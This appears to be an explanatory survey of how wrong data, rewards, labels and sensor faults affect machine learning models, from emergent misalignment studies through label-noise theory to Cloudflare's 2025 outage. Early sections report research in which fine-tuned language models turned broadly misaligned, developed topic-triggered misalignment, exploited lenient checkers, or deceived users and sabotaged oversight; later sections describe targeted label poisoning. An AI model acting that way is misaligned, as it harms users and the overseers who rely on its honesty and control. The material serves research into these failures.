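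They compared the model's internal activity before and after fine-tuning, using a method that splits the activity into features people can interpret. One feature, which responds to the speech of morally questionable characters, became more active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it in the original GPT-4o produced misaligned answers, and weakening it in the misaligned models suppressed them. They propose that the model learned to imitate such characters from its original training text, and that imitating them lowers the loss by making the bad answers more probable. A single broad change can therefore fit thousands of bad answers. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced similar features in four openly available models to web documents about villains and domination.

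Other researchers doubt parts of this account. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, reproduced the effect but found it highly sensitive to superficial properties of the training data. Earlier work had reported that a little good data quickly reverses the misalignment, but most of that rapid recovery disappeared when they controlled for response length. *Position* (2026) reports that after fine-tuning on harmless statements of taste, 5.9% of coherent answers counted as misaligned in one test and 4.5% in another. Some misalignment may therefore come from fine-tuning on unusual data of any kind. This is a serious objection to small reported effects, but a weaker one to the 20% in GPT-4o, where training on secure code had no similar effect.

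### How much wrong data it takes

Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad answers, keeping the total at 6,000. Mild misalignment appeared when 25% of the health answers were subtly wrong, but for code it appeared only when 75% of the answers were insecure. The internal feature was already more active at 5% bad answers, although they found no misalignment in their behavioural test at that level.

Ouyang, T and Jin (2025), in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, ran a similar experiment on GPT-4o and found a higher threshold. Alignment worsened noticeably only when more than 75% of the finance, health or legal answers were wrong, and bad code did not affect it at any share they tried. The paper contradicts itself on smaller shares. Its results section calls the effects of 10 to 25% wrong data insignificant, but its conclusion describes a dramatic loss of skill and safety. Two of the three authors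 work at a data vendor, which has a commercial interest in careful data checking.

Looking for a single threshold is probably a mistake. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) finds that some harmful examples cause much more misalignment than others, and which ones matter most depends on the model. The result also depends on the rest of the training data. *Activation Oracles* (2025) reports that only one of six models trained on an even mix of bad advice and ordinary chat showed significant misalignment, at 18%.

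When errors are confined to one subject, diluting them with correct data can also hide the resulting fault from a standard safety test. In *Conditional misalignment* (2026), researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. When fish recipes made up 10, 20 or 30% of the data, the models gave no misaligned answers to general questions. They gave misaligned answers when a question mentioned fish or the sea, and did so more often as the share of fish recipes rose.

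Researchers produced almost all of these wrong answers deliberately, often by asking another model to write them. Accidental errors may be less harmful, since they don't necessarily suggest a bad character. When Wang and colleagues used natural human-written data instead, broad misalignment appeared only in models that had become slightly incoherent or were slightly misaligned to begin with.

### Wrong rewards

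In reinforcement learning, a language model writes answers, a checker scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. For mathematics, the checker usually compares the final answer with a key, so an error in the key can lead to a wrong reward. Rewards can mislead even when the key is right. *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR* (2026) considers models that reason badly and then guess the correct option. If 40% of attempts contain faulty reasoning and end in a random guess among four options, 10% of all attempts earn a reward despite faulty reasoning. With ten options, the figure is 4%.

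Random checking errors mostly slow learning down. A checker that accepts 90% of correct answers and 10% of wrong ones still rewards correct answers more often, though by a smaller margin than a perfect checker. If it accepts both at the same rate, the rewards contain no information about correctness, and the model should not improve.

Shao and colleagues reported an apparent exception in *Spurious Rewards* (2025). They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small mathematics model from Alibaba, with random rewards. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), its accuracy on the MATH-500 test rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that they also obtained gains by rewarding incorrect answers, or answers that only had the right format. Models from the Llama and OLMo families improved little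 or got worse.

Shao and colleagues attributed the gains to clipping, a rule that limits how much one training step can change the model. In their view, clipping strengthened the model's existing tendencies, and Qwen's tendency to reason in a style resembling computer code suited the test.

*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) instead attributes Qwen's gains from incorrect rewards to contamination, meaning that Qwen had probably seen the test problems before. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen completed the text 54.6% of the time, against 3.8% for Llama 3.1. On a new benchmark that Qwen could not have seen, only correct rewards produced consistent gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) found that rewarding incorrect answers also improved the newer Qwen3-8B, but found weaker evidence that training had brought out memorised answers.

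Contamination explains the MATH-500 result well, but the dispute is not settled. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) describes experiments in which random rewards gave no consistent improvement and sometimes reduced performance. *Checking the Checkers* cites other work that found gains in models outside the Qwen family and judged the effect of clipping too small to explain them. The experiments are hard to compare because they used different prompts, settings and models. They give developers no reason to tolerate wrong rewards, since much of the apparent benefit disappeared on newer tests.

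A model trained on consistently wrong rewards can learn more than just to give wrong answers. Wang and colleagues trained OpenAI's o3-mini with a grader that rewarded inaccurate advice, and the model became broadly misaligned even though it received only scores and no bad answers to copy. In a separate experiment, they trained models to cheat on real coding problems, as a model might learn to do if the tests were too lenient. Those models did not become broadly misaligned, but they deceived users and sabotaged oversight more often.

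A model can exploit a checker's error only if it first produces an answer that triggers the error. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Llama-3.1-8B resisted learning such exploits even after researchers primed it to find them, unlike Qwen models of similar size.

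## Are accidental label errors as harmful as errors an attacker chooses?

Accidental label errors usually harm a model's ordinary accuracy less than errors an attacker chooses. Random errors mainly force a learner to use more data, whereas an attacker who picks which labels to change can make it fail with far fewer errors. The difference is smaller for resistance to attack. In theory, random errors can leave a model nearly as vulnerable to adversarial examples as the worst possible poisoning can, but in a direct comparison on small images, human annotators' mistakes did less damage than random errors.

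### What separates noise from poisoning

Diochnos distinguishes accidental errors from an attacker's by how the examples that go wrong are picked. With noise, chance decides whether an error can occur in each new example as the data is collected, like the toss of a weighted coin. In some noise models, an imaginary adversary then decides what to do with that example and may take all the earlier ones into account, but it can't choose which examples it gets. A poisoner can change only a limited share of the dataset, such as 1%, but chooses the examples where a change does the most harm.

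Older papers often treated poisoning as an extreme kind of noise. In a model called nasty sample noise, for instance, the adversary inspects the whole dataset before choosing which examples to replace. Diochnos counts this as poisoning, despite the name.

In the collection of 100,000 road-sign photographs, random noise at a rate of 1% would mislabel about 1,000 photographs. An attacker who could change 1,000 labels could mislabel all 20 photographs of snowy signs and have 980 changes left.

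### Random flips and ordinary accuracy

Probably approximately correct (PAC) learning is a theory used to work out how much data a learner needs. The learner picks a rule from a family of possible rules after seeing a sample of examples. "Approximately correct" means that the chosen rule's risk is below a limit ε, such as 5%. "Probably" means that the learner achieves this with probability at least 1 − δ, since any sample may be unrepresentative by chance. Both conditions must hold whatever distribution the examples come from. Diochnos treats the case of two categories, so suppose for now that every sign shows either 50 or 80.

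In 1988, Angluin and Laird studied what happens when every label flips with the same probability η, which is below one half. A rule with risk R can disagree with a noisy label in two ways. Either the rule is wrong and the label is right, which has probability (1 − η)R, or the rule is right and the label has flipped, which has probability η(1 − R). Adding these gives

disagreement rate = η + (1 − 2η)R

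The rule with the lowest risk therefore has the lowest expected disagreement rate. At 10% noise, a rule with a risk of 2% disagrees with 11.6% of the labels, and a rule with a risk of 5% disagrees with 14%. The gap between them is 2.4 percentage points, down from 3 without noise. At 40% noise, the two rates are 40.4% and 41%, a gap of only 0.6 points.

A smaller lead is harder to detect in a sample. The number of examples needed to detect it grows with the inverse square of its size, so noise multiplies the data requirement by 1/(1 − 2η)². That is about 1.6 times as much data at 10% noise and 25 times as much at 40%. In full, for a family of H rules that includes a perfect one, it is enough to have

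m ≥ 2/(ε²(1 − 2η)²) × ln(2H/δ)

examples and to pick the rule with the fewest disagreements. With a million rules, ε = 5% and δ = 1%, this formula gives about 15,300 examples without noise, 23,900 at 10% noise and 382,000 at 40%. At the 1% noise of the road-sign collection, the extra cost is about 4%. Laird later found a tighter bound, in which the requirement grows with 1/ε instead of 1/ε².

The learner needs an upper limit on η to calculate how much data is enough, but it can estimate this limit from the data. A perfect rule disagrees with the noisy labels at exactly the rate η, so if the family contains such a rule, the lowest disagreement rate in a large sample is close to η.

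This result is reassuring about data, but it doesn't cover computing time. Angluin and Laird also proved that for some simple families of rules, finding the rule with the fewest disagreements is NP-hard, so no known method does it quickly in every case. Diochnos points out that other methods can still efficiently learn the family Angluin and Laird used in their proof.

A more serious limit is that annotators mislabel some pictures more often than others. The correct rule still has the lowest expected disagreement with the labels as long as the error rate is below one half for every picture. The low-sun photographs, with half their labels wrong, are exactly at that threshold. Where annotators are wrong more often than right, more data makes the learner more confident in the wrong answer.

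### Chosen errors and ordinary accuracy

Kearns and Li studied an adversary who gets to replace each training example, both picture and label, with probability β. They proved that no learner can guarantee an error below about β/(1 − β), however much data it has. At β = 5%, the limit is about 5.3%.

The proof needs only two kinds of input. Suppose one photograph in 19 shows a sign of a new design, and two rules agree on all other signs but label the new design differently, one as 50 and the other as 80. Among 10,000 examples, the adversary can replace about 500. Of the remaining 9,500, one in 19, or 500, show the new design with the correct label. The adversary replaces its 500 examples with photographs of the new design carrying the opposite label. The training data now contain 500 examples of each label for the new design, and would contain the same mixture if the other rule were the true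 one. The learner has to guess, and a wrong guess makes it misread one sign in 19, or 5.3%. With a million examples, the counts would be larger but still tied.

An adversary who can change only the labels is much weaker. Out of 10,000 photographs, about 526 show the new design. The adversary can access a random 5% of these, or about 26, so about 500 labels stay correct and the majority is right. By a theorem of Sloan's that Diochnos presents, the amount of data that suffices for random flips at rate η also suffices when an adversary, given access to labels at that rate, chooses whether to flip each one.

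The proof starts from a sample in which the adversary has corrupted every label it could, which is the same as random noise. The adversary's only other option is to leave some of those labels correct. Each label it leaves correct removes one disagreement from the perfect rule and at most one from any bad rule, so this never improves a bad rule's fit relative to the perfect rule's. Diochnos remarks that the word "malicious" is therefore a little odd, because a sample with malicious label noise generally contains fewer wrong labels than one with random noise.

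The argument relies on having two categories and a perfect rule in the family. With 41 kinds of sign, an adversary could make every error point to the same wrong sign, while random errors would be spread over the 40 wrong signs. The adversary's chosen label could therefore outnumber the correct one at a much lower error rate than random noise would need.

A poisoner who changes only labels, but picks which ones, needs to corrupt fewer examples than either adversary. Relabelling 264 of the 526 photographs of the new design leaves most of them with the wrong label. Those 264 are 2.6% of the dataset, about half of what the adversary in Kearns and Li's proof used, and relabelling them causes the same 5.3% error.

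Diochnos gives a general version of this attack. The inputs are strings of zeros and ones, and the correct label depends only on how many ones a string contains. For each possible count, the learner adopts the majority label among the training examples with that count. The poisoner picks counts that together make up slightly more than a share ε of all inputs, then flips just over half of the labels at each of those counts. With long enough strings and a large enough sample, changing slightly more than ε/2 of the labels forces an error of at least ε. For example, a poisoner who can change a little over 5% of the labels can keep the learner from getting its error below 10%. Flipping 5% of the labels at random would only increase the amount of data the learner needs by about 23%.

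Diochnos calls the result catastrophic, but it is catastrophic only in the sense that the learner misses its target. In his example, changing 5% of the labels causes about 10% error, so the poisoner roughly doubles the effect of each change. The loss is more serious for anyone who depends on the affected inputs. In the road-sign version, average accuracy falls by about five points, but the recogniser misreads every sign of the new design.

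Experiments with neural networks suggest that an attacker has less influence on average accuracy than the example implies. *A Law of Adversarial Risk, Interpolation, and Label Noise* (Paleka and Sanyal, 2022) notes that flipping a few labels can significantly raise the error of older methods such as logistic regression, but that neural networks' test error has been surprisingly hard to raise this way. It cites work by Lu and colleagues in which, on some datasets, poisoning reduced test accuracy about as much as random noise did.

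Poisoning works in Diochnos's example because the errors are concentrated, and accidental errors can be concentrated too. In the low-sun photographs, one more wrong label would make 80 the majority label. A poisoner who wanted the recogniser to fail in low sun could hardly have placed the errors better. But a poisoner can choose any group of pictures, while accidental errors fall in whichever group the annotators find difficult.

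All of these results measure accuracy on the distribution that the training data came from. A model that scores higher there usually also scores higher after a distribution shift. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (2024) reports that this relationship can fail to hold when models fit label noise exactly and the inputs contain nuisance features, which have no bearing on the correct label. The recogniser with the best test score may then not be the best one for a new town. The proof covers only the smallest-weights solution that Bartlett and colleagues studied, but the paper also reports experiments on realistic datasets.

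### How one wrong label endangers its neighbours

A model can have high accuracy and still be easy to attack. Adversarial risk measures this second property. It is the share of inputs that some small permitted change would make the model misclassify:

adversarial risk = probability that some x′ within distance ρ of x has h(x′) ≠ c(x)

Here x comes from D, as before, and ρ is the largest change that the attacker may make. For images, researchers commonly let the attacker change every pixel by up to ρ, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white). If ρ is 0, adversarial risk equals ordinary risk.

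*How benign is benign overfitting?* (Sanyal, Dokania and colleagues, 2020) links this measure to label noise. A model that fits every training example gives the wrong answer for each mislabelled one. If a correctly classified photograph lies within ρ of a mislabelled one, an attacker can alter it to match the mislabelled photograph, and the model will then misclassify it.

Suppose that a new photograph of a 50 sign has 100 training photographs within distance ρ, and that each label has a 1% chance of being wrong. The chance that all 100 labels are right is 0.99^100, or about 37%, so there is about a 63% chance that at least one is wrong, which is enough to make the new photograph vulnerable. With ten nearby photographs the chance would be about 10%, and with 1,000 it would be over 99.99%.

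None of this has to affect ordinary accuracy. A model could be right about every possible picture except the exact mislabelled ones in its training set. A car's camera will practically never produce one of those pictures again, pixel for pixel, so the model's ordinary risk is zero. But if every photograph has 100 neighbours, the model's adversarial risk is still 63%.

In their first experiment to look for this effect, Sanyal and colleagues made 4,000 noisy copies of two handwritten digits, a 0 and a 1, flipped some of the labels, and trained networks on them. They then attacked the networks by repeatedly changing each input slightly in the direction that raised the loss. When the copies were almost identical, the network could not distinguish the mislabelled ones from the rest, so it could not memorise them, and both test error and adversarial error stayed low. When the copies varied more,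 the network fitted every label. For the most varied copies, test error stayed very close to zero over a range of noise rates while adversarial error jumped.

On the full MNIST collection, adversarial error also rose sharply as label noise increased, while test error rose much more slowly. In the two-digit experiment, Sanyal and colleagues plotted the network's internal representation of each image and found that most of the successful adversarial examples lay close to mislabelled training images, as the theory predicts. Far fewer adversarial examples succeeded at step 20 of training, when the network had learned only the correct labels, than at step 160, when it had also fitted the wrong ones. This supports the idea that stopping training early protects a network partly by keeping it from memorising wrong labels.

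Adversarial training, in which a network trains on inputs that an attack has already altered, also leaves some wrong labels unfitted. Sanyal and colleagues gave random labels to 15% of MNIST's 60,000 training images. An ordinary network fitted all of the training labels, while an adversarially trained one misclassified 997 training images, 994 of which had random labels. About 8,100 labels would have been wrong, because a random label is correct about one time in ten, so the adversarially trained network still fitted roughly seven in eight of the wrong labels.

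### Random errors and the worst poisoning

The theorem by Sanyal and colleagues requires the data to lie in small regions that each contain only one category. Paleka and Sanyal removed this condition. Let N be the smallest number of balls of radius ρ/2 that cover every possible input, where a ball is the set of all inputs within a given distance of a central one. If the training set has at least

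m ≥ (8N/η) × ln(2N/δ)

examples, then with probability at least 1 − δ, every classifier that fits all the labels has an adversarial risk of at least 1/4. It doesn't matter whether the classifier is a neural network or how its makers trained it. With N = 100, noise of 1% and δ = 5%, about 660,000 examples are enough.

The proof follows the neighbour argument. A limited number of balls of radius ρ/2 contains much of the data, and a large enough training set will have a mislabelled example in each ball. Any two points in a ball are at most ρ apart, so one mislabelled example makes every input in the ball with the same true category vulnerable.

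The theorem can also apply to only part of the data, with weaker requirements. If 20% of inputs fit into one ball, a number of examples proportional to 1/η is enough to guarantee an adversarial risk of 5%. Dense groups of near-identical inputs are therefore the first to become vulnerable.

Paleka and Sanyal then compared random flips with deliberate poisoning. Their poisoner adds examples with wrong labels wherever they do the most harm, up to a share η of the m training examples. In the random case, each label flips with probability η. They proved that

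adversarial risk from random flips at distance 2ρ ≥ ½ × adversarial risk from poisoning at distance ρ

as long as the dataset with random flips is larger by a factor of about ln m, and the poisoner can endanger a substantial share of inputs.

Both allowances are needed because random errors are not aimed. A poisoner places one wrong example at the centre of each neighbourhood and endangers everything within ρ of it. A random error can land anywhere in the neighbourhood, so the furthest input may be up to 2ρ away. Random errors also land in some neighbourhoods several times before they reach others. Someone collecting picture cards from random packets has the same problem and needs about N ln N cards to get all N kinds.

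The noise rate in the theorem is the same for random and chosen errors, but the number of errors can differ, so the theorem doesn't imply that one random error is nearly as harmful as one chosen by an attacker. For m = 50,000, ln m is about 11, so the dataset with random flips may need around 11 times as many examples and, at the same rate, 11 times as many wrong labels. Doubling ρ also lets the attacker make a more visible change.

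The comparison also concerns the total share of vulnerable inputs, whereas an attacker may care about only one. To make cars misread a particular sign, the attacker needs only a wrong label on a training image similar to photographs of that sign. A poisoner can add that label, but an attacker relying on random noise has to hope that a similar image was mislabelled, or search for another sign for which this happened. Random noise therefore provides many weaknesses to an attacker who will accept any target. Sanyal and colleagues also warn that someone could add label noise to a dataset to make models vulnerable without reducing their test accuracy.

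### Why the bounds do not explain real images

The sample size in Paleka and Sanyal's theorem depends on N, which is enormous for images. MNIST images have 784 pixels, and covering all possible images of that size takes about (1/ρ)^784 balls of radius ρ. For ρ = 0.2, Paleka and Sanyal estimate that the theorem requires at least 10^784 training examples. But experiments by Sanyal and colleagues had already shown a strong effect with 50,000 examples.

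Real images take up only a small part of the space of possible pictures, so the true N must be smaller. Paleka and Sanyal calculated from measurements on CIFAR-10 that this could explain the difference only if the data had fewer than two dimensions. Two numbers would then be enough to describe any photograph of a cat or lorry, which they call unrealistic.

A better proof could not close the gap without further assumptions. Paleka and Sanyal construct data in d dimensions where a classifier can fit every wrong label among 1.01^d examples and still have an adversarial risk close to zero when d is large. In high dimensions, the training examples are so far apart that a classifier can fit each wrong label within a tiny region without making other inputs vulnerable to attack.

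Ordinary networks evidently don't fit mislabelled points by making exceptions for those points alone. Paleka and Sanyal use data on a line to compare two families of classifiers. One can fit the mislabelled points without changing its answer anywhere else. The other can fit them only by also changing its answer across a wide strip just above the line, so an attacker can get many correctly labelled points misclassified by moving them up into the strip. Both fit the same labels, but only the second becomes highly vulnerable. Paleka and Sanyal present this as an illustration of what networks may be doing, and their conjecture that simple networks become vulnerable with realistic amounts of data is unproven.

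Label noise may also change which features a network uses. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) describes three image networks trained on Caltech101, a set of object photographs, and on five copies with increasing shares of random labels. As the noise increased, the networks stopped favouring broad patterns in the image and relied equally on fine detail, which small changes disturb more easily. If this holds generally, a wrong label could make a network less reliable on images very different from the mislabelled one.

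### Newer results on exact fitting

Peng and Yang (2026), in *On damage of interpolation to adversarial robustness in regression*, study models that predict numbers, with random errors in the training labels. They measure the average squared error after an attacker has moved each input by up to r in the most damaging direction. For models that fit the labels exactly, even the best method has an extra error of roughly

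average over inputs x of the largest squared label error among training examples within r of x

A model that does not fit the labels exactly can avoid this term. Exact fitting need not slow learning when there is no attacker, so it does this damage only under attack.

More data can make the problem worse, an effect Peng and Yang call the curse of sample size. With r fixed, a larger training set has more examples near each input, and the largest of their label errors grows. More data would never hurt an ordinary learner in this way.

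Peng and Yang demonstrated the effect on a simple curve, using 80 training examples and inputs between −2 and 2. The table gives the median error over 100 runs.

| Method | How closely it fits the noisy labels | Error without attack | Error when the attacker can move inputs by 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local polynomial | no requirement | 0.072 | 0.158 |
| Same, adjusted at the training inputs | to within about 0.9 | 0.072 | 0.203 |
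| Same, adjusted at the training inputs | to within 0.3 | 0.072 | 0.489 |
| Singular kernel | exactly | 0.093 | 0.827 |
| Copy the nearest example | exactly | 0.534 | 0.959 |
| Neural network with the smallest weights | exactly | 0.823 | 2.639 |

Most of the vulnerability comes from fitting the labels too closely. The first three methods differ only at the 80 training inputs, so they are equally accurate on new inputs. Under attack, the method that fits the labels most closely has three times the error of the method that isn't required to fit them. The loosely fitted method has only slightly more error than the method without that requirement, which agrees with Peng and Yang's proof that mild fitting adds almost no error.

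Peng and Yang conclude that a network that fits noisy data this closely cannot achieve the best possible robustness, however it is designed. That follows within their model, but it is a weak guide to image recognition. Up to a constant factor, the damage becomes severe when r reaches n^(−1/d), where n is the number of examples and d is the number of dimensions. For 50,000 pictures of 784 pixels, this is 0.986, almost the whole range from black to white. They acknowledge that high dimensions can weaken the effect. Their theory also assumes that the data fill the whole space fairly evenly, which photographs don't, so it has the same problem with real images as the earlier bound.

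Peng and Yang cite a proof by Hao and Zhang that a linear model's adversarial risk can grow without limit even when its overfitting is benign for ordinary accuracy. But *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers* (2026) summarises work by Wang and colleagues showing that adversarial training can bring two-layer networks close to the lowest possible adversarial risk. Fitting the training data exactly through ordinary training therefore seems more dangerous than overfitting in general.

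### Human mistakes and random flips

All of these theorems assume random noise, but human annotators make different kinds of mistakes. Paleka and Sanyal tested whether this difference matters, using the CIFAR images that Wei and colleagues had paid workers to relabel. They trained the same network design on three versions of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 until it fitted every label. One version had the original labels, another had the workers' labels, and the third had labels flipped at random at the same rate as the workers' errors, about 9% for CIFAR-10 and 40% for CIFAR-100. They then attacked all of the networks.

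Random label flips made networks more vulnerable than human labelling errors did on both datasets. On CIFAR-10, the network that had fitted the human errors was almost as robust as the one trained on the original labels, even though 9% of its training labels were wrong.

Paleka and Sanyal argue that this is because people mostly mislabel unusual pictures, which have few neighbours. In their simple model, half of all inputs belong to a few common subpopulations and the other half to many rare ones. Random flips soon put wrong labels in every common subpopulation, and any classifier that fits them is vulnerable on a substantial share of inputs. If the same number of errors falls only on the rare subpopulations, a classifier can fit them all with an adversarial risk of about the number of common subpopulations divided by the number of rare ones. With 10 common and 1,000 rare subpopulations,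 that is about 1%.

The real data are consistent with this. The CIFAR-10 images that workers mislabelled had higher memorisation scores than the average image in their category, which indicates that they were less typical. Consistent mistakes, such as labelling trucks as automobiles, may be another reason, since a network can learn them without treating each image as an exception. They would make the network less accurate on trucks without causing scattered errors on automobiles and horses.

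The experiment used one network design, one kind of attack and very small pictures, so it is too narrow to show that human errors are harmless in general. It also averaged its results over all test images. If human errors are concentrated in rare subpopulations, the damage is too, and it barely changes the average. In the road-sign example, a clear 50 sign would then be hard to attack because few of its neighbours have wrong labels, while a sign in low sun would be easy to attack, or the recogniser would misread it even without an attack.

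Neither Peng and Yang's study nor the Caltech101 study answers this question, because the experiments described here used artificial random noise.

### Clean labels do not make a model robust

Sanyal and colleagues found that correcting wrong labels does not remove most of a network's vulnerability to adversarial examples, so wrong labels are not the main cause. They found some wrong labels in the original MNIST and CIFAR-10 training sets, and ordinary networks had fitted them, but these errors are too few to explain how vulnerable the networks are.

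They attribute much of the rest to training that favours simple boundaries between categories. A simple boundary can separate all the training examples correctly and still pass very close to many of them, so that a small change moves an input across it. To show that this can happen without any label noise, they constructed data on which every straight boundary that fits the examples leaves some inputs vulnerable, while a more complicated boundary leaves none. The proof guarantees only that at least 0.05% of inputs are vulnerable, so it shows that the effect exists but not that it is large.

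In experiments by Sanyal and colleagues on artificial data with no wrong labels, ordinary networks drew boundaries close to many of the examples, and adversarial training moved the boundaries further away. More detailed labels also helped. CIFAR-100 groups its hundred fine categories into a smaller number of broad ones. The researchers trained one network on the broad categories and another on the fine ones, then added up the second network's scores within each broad category so that both predicted broad categories. The second network had a lower adversarial error at every attack strength they tried.

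## What happens when sensors fail or records are corrupted?

A dataset with perfect labels can still contain wrong inputs. A sensor fault distorts a measurement as the device takes it. A record fault enters later, when someone stores, copies or combines the data, or fails to update them. Either kind can reach a machine learning system through its training set or through the inputs the model receives after training, and the damage differs between these two routes.

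### Common faults and their two routes

The table follows nine faults along both routes. Lidar is a sensor that measures distances by timing reflected laser pulses.

| Fault | Example | In the training set | In a finished model's input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | A thermometer reads slightly higher each month | The sensor's ageing looks like a change in the world | Errors grow with no clear starting point |
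| Stuck value | A speed sensor always reports 50 km/h | The model learns to give the reading little weight | The model relies on a plausible but false reading |
| Dropout | A camera delivers no pictures | Examples go missing, often from the hardest conditions | The model gets a blank or a substitute value |
| Noise | Dark photographs are grainy | The model learns too weak a link between input and answer | Answers vary for the same scene |
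| Misalignment | A lidar points 1° off the camera's axis | The model learns to rely less on one of the two | The model attaches one object's distance to another |
| Duplicate | A database holds the same record three times | The record counts three times | A count or file becomes too large |
| Missing field | Software stores a blank weight as 0 kg | The model learns from the 0 as if it were real | The model calculates with the 0 |
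| Wrong unit | Someone enters pounds in a kilogram column | Two scales blur into one | The input is 2.2 times too large |
| Outdated entry | A register lists a sign that workers have removed | The model learns how things used to be | The model gives an answer that was once right |

A small error in a sensor's alignment causes a larger position error the farther away an object is. If a lidar points 1° away from where the software assumes, the software places an object 50 metres ahead about 0.87 metres to one side of its true position. Timing errors have a similar effect. One sensor may lag behind another by a tenth of a second, and a car at 20 metres per second travels two metres in that time.

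A sensor fault that stays the same in training and in use may do no harm. If a thermometer always reads 2° too high, a model trained on its readings learns the right answer for each one. Errors start when a technician replaces the thermometer with an accurate one, because each temperature then produces a reading 2° lower than it did in training.

Random noise works in a similar way. Suppose a model predicts one number from another by fitting a straight line, and the sensor adds random noise to the input. If the true input has variance v and the noise has variance s², then with plenty of data

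learned slope = true slope × v/(v + s²)

When the variance of the noise is a quarter of the true variance, the learned slope is 80% of the true one. This flatter line is the best straight-line prediction as long as the noise continues. But if a perfect sensor replaces the noisy one, the model underestimates the effect of every departure from the average by a fifth. Engineers therefore need to check whether a sensor still behaves as it did when they collected the training data, as well as whether it is accurate.

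Duplicates matter most in large collections of text. In *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better*, Lee, Ippolito and colleagues (2021) found one 61-word sentence more than 60,000 times in C4, a widely used collection of web pages. Models they trained without the duplicates produced memorised text about a tenth as often. Some duplicates appeared in both the training and test portions of standard datasets, a form of contamination.

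### Measuring tolerance

Testers measure how well a model tolerates a fault by adding the fault to clean test data at several strengths and recording how the error rate rises. The best-known version for images is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019) set out in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. It applies 15 kinds of corruption to ImageNet photographs, each at five levels of severity. Three are types of noise, four are blurs (from poor focus, frosted glass, motion and zoom), and four imitate snow, frost, fog and altered brightness. The rest are low contrast, warping, pixelation and heavy JPEG compression.

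Some corruptions are harder than others at the same nominal level, so Hendrycks and Dietterich compare each network with AlexNet, an image network from 2012. Let E(s,c) be the error rate of the network under test for corruption c at severity s, and let A(s,c) be AlexNet's. Then

corruption error for c = [E(1,c) + … + E(5,c)] / [A(1,c) + … + A(5,c)]

The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of this ratio over the 15 corruptions, written as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100% by definition, and a lower score is better.

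A network can have a low mCE simply because it recognises clean pictures well. To isolate the effect of corruption, Hendrycks and Dietterich also calculate a relative measure, subtracting each network's clean error rate from its corrupted ones before dividing. In an invented example, AlexNet's error rates for blur are 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90%, which add up to 350, and a newer network's add up to 260. The newer network's corruption error is therefore 74%. But if AlexNet gets 40% of clean pictures wrong and the newer network only 20%, blur has added 150 points to AlexNet's total and 160 to the newer network's. The newer network scores 107% on the relative measure because blur raises its error rates slightly more than AlexNet's.

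Hendrycks and Dietterich found much the same in real networks. ResNet-50, from 2015, had a clean error rate of 23.9%, compared with AlexNet's 43.5%, and an mCE of 76.7%, but the relative measure had barely changed. Larger networks and training sets have since reduced the mCE to about 39% for the strongest network in *A ConvNet for the 2020s* by Liu, Mao and colleagues (2022).

An average over 15 corruptions does not reliably predict how well a particular machine will perform. It gives frosted glass the same weight as motion blur, although motion blur is far more common in images from a car's camera. A computer program also applies the corruptions one at a time, and snow added to an existing photograph is easier to handle than a winter scene unlike anything in the training data.

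### When a car loses a camera or lidar

Many experimental driving systems combine several cameras with a lidar and convert their signals into an overhead map of the surroundings. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking and Improving Bird's Eye View Perception Robustness in Autonomous Driving*, tested 33 models that build such maps. They simulated blur, poor light, failed cameras and missing frames. Models that performed better on clean data generally also performed better with faults. Models that used a longer series of past frames were more robust, presumably because an earlier frame can replace a missing one.

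In models that use both lidar and cameras, losing the lidar did far more damage than losing the cameras. Lidar measures distance directly, so these models learn to locate objects mainly from it. A second sensor is a poor backup if the model has never learned to work with it alone.

Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried to remove this dependence in *Resilient Sensor Fusion Under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion*. Their model has three decoders, which turn sensor signals into a list of objects. One uses the cameras, another uses the lidar, and the third uses both. For each possible object, another component estimates the quality of the two signals and picks a decoder. The model outperformed earlier ones when the researchers removed a sensor's signal, reduced the number of lidar beams or blocked part of the view.

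Both studies introduced faults into recorded drives and measured object detection, not how often a car would crash. A missing signal is also one of the easier faults to notice. If a camera kept sending the same sharp picture, any component that judges quality from the signal itself would have more trouble noticing the fault.

### Cloudflare's duplicated rows

Cloudflare runs a network that carries traffic between many websites and their visitors. One of its services uses a machine learning model to score how likely each request is to come from an automated program, or bot. The service reads the model's list of input features from a file that a database query regenerates every few minutes.

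On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions at Cloudflare caused a query to return duplicate entries. Willison (2025) quotes a post-mortem by the company's chief executive, Matthew Prince, which explains that the duplicates doubled the size of a file that then spread to every machine in the network. The software that read the file failed because the file now exceeded its size limit.

Accounts of the growth don't quite agree. ThousandEyes, a network monitoring company, says the number of features rose from about 60 to more than 200. Doubling 60 gives only 120, which would have stayed within the limit of 200 reported in a summary of the post-mortem by the blog Stas in Ops (2025). So if there were about 60 features to begin with, the doubling can't refer to the number of features.

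Cloudflare had two generations of this software in service. The newer one crashed, and visitors saw error pages. The older one kept running but, as Stas in Ops notes, gave every request a bot score of 0. A low score suggests a bot, so websites set to block bots could turn away people too. The false scores were less disruptive than the crash but harder to recognise as a fault.

For a time the failures came and went every five minutes, depending on whether the latest file was good or bad, according to Converge Digest's *Cloudflare Traces November 18 Outage to Bot Management Feature File Error*. Staff first suspected a huge attack meant to flood the network, according to Prince's post-mortem, quoted in *Massive Cloudflare outage was triggered by file that suddenly doubled in size*. Staff stopped the new file from spreading and restored an earlier version. The outage began at 11:20 UTC, most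 traffic was flowing again by 14:30, and service fully recovered at 17:06.

Each duplicate row was an exact copy of a correct one, so a check of individual entries would have found no errors. There was nothing wrong with the model either. In the terms of Avižienis and colleagues, the software's inability to handle an oversized file was a dormant fault, and the duplicates activated it.

### A scanning error in language models

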